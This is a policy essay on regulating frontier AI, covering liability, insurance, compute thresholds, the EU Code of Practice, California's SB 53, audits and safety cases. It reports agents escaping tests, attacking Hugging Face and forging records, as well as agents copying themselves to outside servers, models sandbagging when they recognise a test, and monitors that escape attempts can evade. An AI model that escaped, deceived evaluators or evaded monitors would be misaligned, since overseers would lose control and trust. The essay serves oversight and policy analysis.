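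Governments don't always need to see a disaster before regulating. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. They want policymakers to use simulations, tests and comparisons with other industries as well as records of past harm. The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for an AI model's ability to find software flaws, which testers can measure, than for its chance of taking over the world.

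The cheap measures are justified on almost any estimate of the chance of extinction. That doesn't settle whether governments should impose a very expensive measure, such as a long ban, because a ban's value depends on the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

### Risk limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Ziosi and colleagues stress that the aviation authority, not the manufacturers, sets the aviation limit.

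No comparable limit exists for AI. Developers mostly set their own capability thresholds, which measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to hurt anyone. Some developers also compare a new model's risk with that of models already available. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise unnoticed. If a model were followed by ten more, each 10% riskier than the one before, the last would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

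Spreading the 2022 forecasts evenly over the years to 2100 allows a rough comparison with the British limits. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction works out at about one in 20,000 a year, which is inside the middle band. The AI experts' 3% works out at about one in 2,600 a year, which is unacceptable by the nuclear standard. A regulator would presumably want a stricter limit than these for a risk that could kill everyone at once.

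Governments could copy a risk limit from nuclear power, but they would struggle to show that an AI company had met it. Nuclear engineers break an accident into smaller failures. If a pump and its backup each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 10,000. Engineers can test pumps thousands of times and look for anything, such as a flood, that would disable both.

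This method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this assumption doesn't hold for general-purpose models in open-ended environments, and that nobody agrees on the best method for modelling AI risk. A second AI that monitors the first is also a less reliable backup than a second pump, because both models might misunderstand the same situation or hide the same problem.

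Until methods for estimating the risk of extinction improve, a limit of one in a million would probably lead to paperwork with invented numbers. A limit on something testers can measure, such as how often agents leave a test environment without permission, would be easier to enforce, though its connection to extinction would be uncertain.

### Making companies pay afterwards

Governments can also leave companies to choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. This is attractive because a developer usually knows more than a regulator about its models and the cost of each precaution. Under negligence law, victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful.

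Liability works badly for the largest harms, because nobody can sue after extinction and a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected cost is only $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

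The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Courts could then make the company pay for the risk it took, which they could not do after human extinction.

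Suppose a company creates a one-in-a-million chance of $1,000 trillion in harm by training a model. The expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a near miss. For example, the model might seize control of part of a power grid and do $500 million in damage before engineers stop it. If a court would add $100 billion in punitive damages in that case, the company's expected payment for the catastrophic risk is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. This gives it a reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing that risk before training the model.

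The probabilities are still unknown under this approach, and the court rather than the regulator has to estimate them. If the jury thought the chance of catastrophe was one in 10,000, the right award would be $10 trillion, which no company could pay. The two sides would call experts whose estimates might easily differ that much.

American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants them available without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A ninefold limit would allow about $4.5 billion in the power-grid case, not $100 billion.

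The proposal also depends on near misses. Carlsmith expects smaller failures before a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face may be one, though a court would have to decide how close it came to something worse. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first serious failure could be the last, there may be no suitable case to bring.

### Insurance and the nuclear model

Weil would require AI companies to carry insurance, so that a large damages award would not bankrupt them. An insurer that might have to pay has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the worst ones. Unlike a court, the insurer would also have to price the risk before any harm occurred.

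Insurers set prices from past claims, which barely exist for AI catastrophes. They also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion in capital, a thousandth of the harm in the example above. Since January 2026, standard contract wording has let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies.

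Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators buy as much private cover as they can get, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators' liability stops there, and Congress would decide how to deal with any further costs.

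When nuclear operators share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. A similar pool for AI developers could give Google a financial interest in how OpenAI tests its agents. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with more than 90 American reactors, so each would have to contribute far more.

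The cap on nuclear operators' liability is also a subsidy, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion, several times the American compensation pool. A cap on AI liability would weaken the incentive to prevent the harms that worry regulators most, though without one there might be no insurance.

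### Europe's withdrawn directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their cases. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, courts could also have presumed, in some cases, that the breach caused the AI's harmful behaviour. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so victims who need to prove negligence must rely on national law.

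The EU did update its Product Liability Directive, and the new version applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. Manufacturers can also usually escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence especially suited to unprecedented AI failures.

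## Which models and companies the rules cover

A law that requires precautions has to say in advance who must take them, whereas a court can decide after an accident who should pay for it. Hugging Face hosts more than two million AI models, and almost none of them could help anyone build a weapon or take over a company's network. If the law imposed the same safety duties on all of them, small developers would pay to guard against dangers their models can't pose, and regulators would have to look for a few dangerous systems among a huge number of harmless ones.

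Lawmakers use thresholds to limit which models and companies the rules cover. Banking law does the same: American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision than smaller ones. Bommasani and colleagues list four things an AI law could base its thresholds on: the size of the developer, the cost of building a model, the model's abilities, and how widely people use it. California, New York and Illinois set thresholds for training compute, which is a measure of cost, and for the developer's revenue. The EU starts from training compute but lets the European Commission also consider abilities and use.

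Any threshold will treat some nearly identical models differently. For rare but extreme harms, missing a dangerous model is much worse than burdening a safe one. This is an argument for a low threshold with an easy exemption for safe models.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. For language models, a simple formula comes close:

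training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act covers this model because it presumes that any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk. California's SB 53 does not cover it because the threshold there is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

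DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, falls below both limits. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the formula counts only those. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European limit. Counting all the parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above that limit.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives figures for four well-known models. The developers reported those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, and Epoch AI estimated the other two.

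| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU limit? | Above California's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

None of the four exceeds California's limit, not even GPT-5, which OpenAI released the month before California enacted SB 53. OpenAI could still be a frontier developer because of another model, but if Epoch AI's estimate is right, duties that apply to each new frontier model would not apply to GPT-5.

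One advantage of a compute limit is that developers have to plan and pay for a large training run in advance, so they should know before it ends that they will cross the limit, as Pinsent Masons notes from the AI Act's recitals. They can measure a model's abilities properly only once it exists, which is too late for any precaution the law requires during training.

The European limit is also only a presumption. A provider can contest it by showing that its model's abilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

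The current text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, also requires the Commission to update the figure when technical progress makes this necessary. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new figure, but only legislators can adopt it. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53.

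### How a capable model can stay under the limit

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they cut it to a third every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, below even the European limit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the compute used by the largest developers doubles about every six months, which would make the largest training runs 16 times bigger in two years. A fixed compute limit then covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. It also misses small models with abilities that once required a giant one.

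A developer can also train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This may need little compute, because most of the compute went into training the stronger model. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later changes a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A model trained from scratch on a rival's answers is arguably a new model, so the rival's compute would not count. The Commission's guidelines say that smaller variants of a large general-purpose model are also general-purpose models, but this alone doesn't make them models with systemic risk.

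Both laws include later training stages, which are easier to count, at least when one company does all the work. A model that starts with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then gets another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning crosses California's limit of 10^26. But if one company did the original training and another did the reinforcement learning, lawyers could argue that neither was a frontier developer, because SB 53 defines the term by the compute that a person "has used, or intends to use", and neither company would have used 10^26.

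Compute spent after training doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model can make up for a smaller training run by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. If a model writes a working exploit in 5% of attempts, and a program checks 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 92%. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 in this way, and neither law would cover it.

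This method works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. It therefore probably matters more for hacking, where a program can test 50 exploits in an afternoon, than for biology, where growing 50 batches of virus takes longer.

Regulators may not know the true figure either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the EU relies on the developers' own numbers and has no independent technical way to verify them. Citing New York's experience with an earlier AI law, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. They conclude, and Ansari largely agrees, that compute may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply and finds developers who deserve a closer look.

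### Why revenue is a poor guide to danger

SB 53 imposes its full set of duties only on companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. New York and Illinois use the same figure. In California, a smaller company that crosses the compute limit is still a frontier developer but has fewer duties.

A revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of a large compliance department, and accountants can settle most disputes about it. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company's models can do. OpenAI reportedly earned only about $30 million in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. A start-up could spend billions of its investors' dollars on a powerful model before it had any revenue.

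Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. They also warn that tests of company size can cover large businesses that are only experimenting with AI. California mostly avoids this second problem by combining its two limits, since a carmaker with $100 billion in revenue is covered only if it also trains a very large model. It has not solved the first. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that California may then need another law.

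### Measuring what a model can do

A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability in a test, whatever its size and whoever built it. This would include efficient and distilled models. But someone has to design the tests, run them on each new model and replace them when they become too easy. Developers also need to know which tests count and how many attempts a model gets.

The companies' own capability thresholds differ, so they are no substitute. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber risk and introduced safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, but crossed no threshold because Anthropic had none for cyber attacks.

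Anterola and colleagues use this case to argue for common minimum thresholds, which companies could make stricter. Their lowest cyber threshold would require stronger safeguards for any model that completed The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens and a preset number of attempts.

They want to use a statistical lower bound on the success rate, rather than the rate itself, to decide whether a model has crossed this threshold, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. However, with their proposed method, a single success raises the bound above zero, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. The token budget also matters, because success rates keep rising as models get more tokens.

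There is still no usable threshold for biological weapons, because no agreed test covers the physical steps of an attack. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to providing one. Claude Opus 4 raised the experts' scores for written protocols to 1.82 times the level without it, and Opus 4.5 to 1.97 times, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no reported margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also perform worse than it could if it recognises that it is being tested.

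The companies are closer to agreement on AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's is double the normal rate, which Anterola and colleagues interpret as an average over a year. If "several months" means three, both thresholds amount to an extra year of progress, because OpenAI's would mean 15 months' worth in three months and Anthropic's would mean two years' worth in one year.

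Anterola and colleagues propose using the fivefold rate, sustained for at least three months, as the common threshold. They would measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend, so Mythos Preview would not have crossed the threshold. The weakness of this measure is that it detects progress made before the new model could contribute to research, and a company could avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release.

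Most of these tests need only a few days' access to a model, and none depends on how the developer built it. I would use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones need the strictest safeguards. This would miss a dangerous model trained with little compute unless the regulator could also order a test when it had other reasons for concern.

### Models used only inside the company

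A company can use a powerful model for months without releasing it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own tests, and if AI begins to speed up its own development, that will also happen mainly inside companies. A law that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover either case.

Legal analysts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that companies use only internally. The Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that it regulates only models on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Pistillo, which finds that the Act covers AI systems used internally, with narrow exceptions. A model that writes most of its developer's code would be a difficult case, because the company could call almost any use of it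 research.

California's law covers unreleased models more clearly. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, even if the model is never released. Large developers must also manage the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. But this duty doesn't apply to companies with little revenue, so it may not cover a company that keeps its best model to itself and has little to sell.

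*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine internal use as well. It defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best available. This definition keeps up with the technology, unlike a fixed FLOP threshold, but someone has to decide which system is best and how far behind the others are.

### Open-weight models

Once people have copied an open-weight model, neither the developer nor a government can recall it, and a criminal who runs it on their own computers has no account to close. Precautions therefore have to come before publication.

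Anterola and colleagues estimate that giving the public access to a model with Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, through its developer's service, would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyber crime. Safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of that added harm to bring it down to $1 billion. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions and leave out the help that AI gives defenders. Publishing the model's weights could increase the harm further.

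Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, according to Epoch AI in May 2026 and AISI in July. They are still at the frontier by the one-year definition that Brundage and colleagues use. The delay gives defenders some time. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model six months behind can complete tasks about 40% as long as the best model can. Open-weight models would match today's best model in six months, which is little time for a hospital to replace its old software.

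Supporters of open-weight models argue that these models prevent a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone else depends on. Researchers can examine and modify the models without a developer's permission. Security teams can run them on networks too sensitive to connect to an outside service. The volunteers who maintain PHP could use an open-weight model to search for flaws without applying for special access.

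Most of these benefits don't require developers to publish every model. Researchers can learn a great deal from a year-old model, though defenders may need the latest one if attackers have newer models. The case for openness is weakest for models that can help someone make a biological weapon, because no quick patch would protect people from a new disease. In 2024 the US Commerce Department recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for now, because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

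The AI Act exempts providers of some open-weight models from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on the models. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and details of the model's architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk.

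SB 53's definitions make no exception for open-weight models. Deployment includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so publishing a frontier model's weights triggers the same duties as selling access to it. But someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards does not become a frontier developer, because removing them takes very little compute.

An open-weight model that needed little training compute could therefore fall outside California's law, however dangerous it was. It could also keep its European exemption unless the Commission designated it a systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model for being widely used, which the Act presumes once the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. People who download an open-weight model don't have to register, so the Commission would probably have to rely on tests of what the model can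 do.

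## Rules that require risk assessment, disclosure and audits

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to provide information. A developer must study its model's risks, write down how it will keep them acceptable and report what goes wrong. Regulators need this information because the developer knows far more about the model than they do, which also makes the information hard for them to check.

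### One model under the European Code

The European Commission's Code of Practice contains the most detailed procedure. Companies that have signed it must always examine certain risks, including loss of control, for example when building an AI agent that can work on a computer for several days without supervision.

The company first writes a framework explaining how it will manage the risks of its models. For loss of control, it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company also describes the safeguards required at each tier and forecasts when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached.

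Each company chooses its own risk tiers. One might call the risk unacceptable if its agent copies its own weights to an outside server in more than 10% of test runs. A competitor could choose 1% or 30%, as long as it gave reasons. CSET (2025) sees some value in setting the limit beforehand, because the company then can't adjust it to suit a particular release. The company can still raise the limit by updating its framework, but it must record and explain the change.

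The next step is to write scenarios that make a fear about humanity's future specific enough to measure. In one, an AI agent finds a password for a cloud service during a programming job, copies itself there and keeps running after engineers have ended the original run. Engineers can test for this by building an imitation network, leaving a password in it and recording the percentage of runs in which the agent copies itself.

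Suppose the agent copies itself in 6 of 100 runs. This is below the 10% limit, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 13%. The Code requires a safety margin for such uncertainty, and for tests that don't bring out everything a model can do. The company decides how large the margin is, and if it halves the limit to 5%, the agent fails.

The company must then reduce the risk before developing the agent further, selling it or using it. It might add a program that blocks large file transfers and repeat the test. If the agent now copies itself in none of 100 runs, a true rate above 5% is very unlikely, and the company can declare the risk acceptable.

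A company must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the Code allows a rating such as "moderate". The company can therefore complete the procedure without saying how likely it thinks human extinction is.

The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the company justifies its decision and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, such as giving the agent a new tool. The company also supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can examine more than a summary.

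| Step | Who decides | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and limits of acceptable risk | The company | The full text, within five business days of the company's approval |
| Risks to study | The Code for loss of control and the other three specified risks; the company for the rest | An explanation in the Model Report |
| Scenarios and tests | The company, which must use state-of-the-art methods | Results and samples |
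| Whether the risk is acceptable | The company | A written justification |
| Safeguards | The company | A description that includes their limitations |
| Release | The company | The Model Report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees and gets an interim report |
| Monitoring after release | The company, which also selects outside evaluators | A new report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
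| Incident reports | The Code sets the deadlines; the company investigates whether its model was involved | A first report within 2 to 15 days |

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before a release, but it can act on its own findings. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict access to them since 2 August 2026.

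After the release, the company must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it usually can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. But the company writes the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and it doesn't have to give them access if it shows that the model is at least as safe as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions.

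### When the clock starts on an incident

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. Under the Code, a company has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

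The time limit starts only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI did not connect the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own tests until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. A five-day limit would have expired on 24 July, 11 days after the attack ended. If OpenAI had never made the connection, the limit would never have started. To reduce this problem, the Code directs companies to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media as well as their own records.

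California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act shortens the ordinary limit to 72 hours. For the Hugging Face attack, California's 15-day limit would have expired on 3 August and New York's 72-hour limit on 22 July, but the attack may not have been reportable under either law. Nobody was injured, so it would qualify only if the agents' forged records counted as deception that increased catastrophic risk.

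### Published promises in three states

SB 53 also lets developers set their own limits, but large developers must publish them in an online framework that explains how they assess and respond to catastrophic risk and how they protect their model weights. They must then follow the framework. If a developer promised to withhold any agent that copied itself in at least 10% of tests, then released one that did so in 12%, California's attorney general could sue even if nobody had been hurt. The developer may weaken its promise, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

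Under the European approach, the regulator receives more information and the public receives less. Companies that sign the Code publish only summaries, with sensitive details removed, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. CSET criticises this because it leaves outsiders with little to examine. Full publication is also risky, because a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone get around it. California allows redactions for this reason.

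With each new frontier model, a Californian developer also publishes a transparency report. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because agents can escape while developers are using them internally.

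Employees may know about a problem long before a regulator does. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for these reports. The act gives less protection to an engineer whose job doesn't involve safety. New York's act has no matching section, so workers there must rely on general employment law. In Europe, the AI Office has opened its own whistle-blower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

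From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, while California and New York require them only to describe any outside assessment they used. An annual audit is of little use if anyone can call themselves an auditor, and two Californian laws of 2026 address this problem. AB 1405 concerns the registration and conduct of AI auditors, and SB 813 the independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems.

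The White House chose a voluntary version of the same ideas. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If a company later wrote the same promises into a framework covered by California law, the state could enforce them.

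### What an auditor can check

An auditor can compare a company's statements with its records. If an agent might escape, the auditor could check whether the test environment really lacked a route to the internet, whether anyone had switched off the safeguards, and how quickly staff responded to alarms. An auditor who examined OpenAI's tests in June could have found the connection to the company's software store, where agents had been leaving messages since May, but would probably have missed the unknown flaw in the store that later let the agents escape.

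Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a test of one model can't show whether managers ignore bad results. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

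Even an accurate audit goes out of date. A company that releases a new model every four months would release about three between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to expire automatically when its main assumptions are no longer true, and they want a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they examine pay them, a problem that predates AI. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for advising it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and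 research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company for weeks can see more than one who receives a finished model. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR, a testing organisation that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

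According to Tech Trenches, a blog that is very critical of Anthropic, METR found that AI's ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR reportedly attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The blog also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

Evaluators depend on access that the company can refuse, narrow or end. They may hesitate to publish a harsh finding if they hope to be invited back. But some secrecy is legitimate, since details of a training method could help a competitor or a thief. Brundage and colleagues borrow one remedy from other fields, which is to let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Readers of the public report would still have to trust those few people, but they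 would not have to rely on the company's choice of what to show.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An audit report, by contrast, can list many satisfactory checks without showing that together they make the system safe. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

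The main claim about the agent in the earlier example might be that it will not escape while doing the company's programming work. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several ways to support such a claim. The company could argue that the agent is unable to escape, that controls would stop it, or that it would not try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it fails once the agent becomes capable enough. The company must then rely on its controls and, if the agent learns to defeat those, on the argument that it would not try, which is the hardest of the three to test.

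A safety case also shows which assumptions its conclusion depends on most. If the agent tries to escape once in 10,000 runs and a monitor catches 95% of attempts, a million runs a week would lead to 100 attempts and five escapes. A reviewer can ask how the company knows that the monitor catches 95%, and whether the monitor would do as well against an agent that had studied it.

The justification in a European Model Report resembles a safety case, because the company must explain why the risk is acceptable and when that explanation would fail. The Code doesn't require the company to connect every claim to its evidence, as a safety case does, though a careful company could.

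Safety cases can fail, as one did for the British military's Nimrod surveillance aircraft. In 2006, soon after contractors completed a safety case for the fleet, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractors had left about 40% of the hazards open and had missed the one that destroyed the aircraft. They had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

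AI companies could easily do the same. Ziosi and colleagues argue that some emerging safety practices at AI developers conflict with established risk management or may undermine it. A company that hires 20 people to write frameworks might have fewer people monitoring its agents. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and writing them with the people who operated the aircraft. AI regulators could likewise ask for shorter documents and more raw evidence, such as the complete record of a failed test.

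### Models that recognise a test

All of these documents rely on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing.

Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in the same year that in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good results had depended partly on its suspicion of being tested.

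A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can also be dangerous. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models attacked real companies that they took for part of a simulation. A model that often suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully in the laboratory than in real use, or less carefully.

The European Commission's Code covers part of this problem. It counts a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms as an example of deception, and it requires a safety margin that covers tests that underestimate a model. But nobody knows how large that margin should be. If a model misbehaves only when it is confident that it is not being tested, developers can't use its test score to work out how far to adjust the limit.

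Monitoring real use partly addresses this problem, because a model is less likely to treat the situation as a test. Rare behaviour is also easier to detect there. Seeing no escape attempts in 300 test runs can't rule out a rate of 1%, while a million ordinary runs at that rate would contain about 10,000 attempts. However, monitoring often depends on reading a model's written reasoning, which may get harder. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are technically more difficult to monitor.

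### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

That question was part of the AI Office's first attempt to use its new powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

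The two companies may argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers what happened, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* cites specialists who doubt that the Act applies to incidents during tests. A Commission official has replied that the office won't apply the rules to testing itself, but that they apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

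Even if the Commission wins, its reading makes the precautions a legal duty only after an agent escapes, although they matter most before then. A company that has signed the Code has promised to assess risks throughout development, which narrows the gap, but the promise is voluntary.

On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also wants to know how the companies have changed their safety practices since, Uuk reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they had filed incident reports as the Act requires. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because companies don't always know what their own agents are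 doing.

By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, and the November letters were again requests for information. The Commission can next open an investigation, test a model itself or impose fines. An open letter that Uuk describes, backed by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, urges the Commission to use all these powers if necessary. The letter also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what the companies themselves declare, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking compute use and test results.

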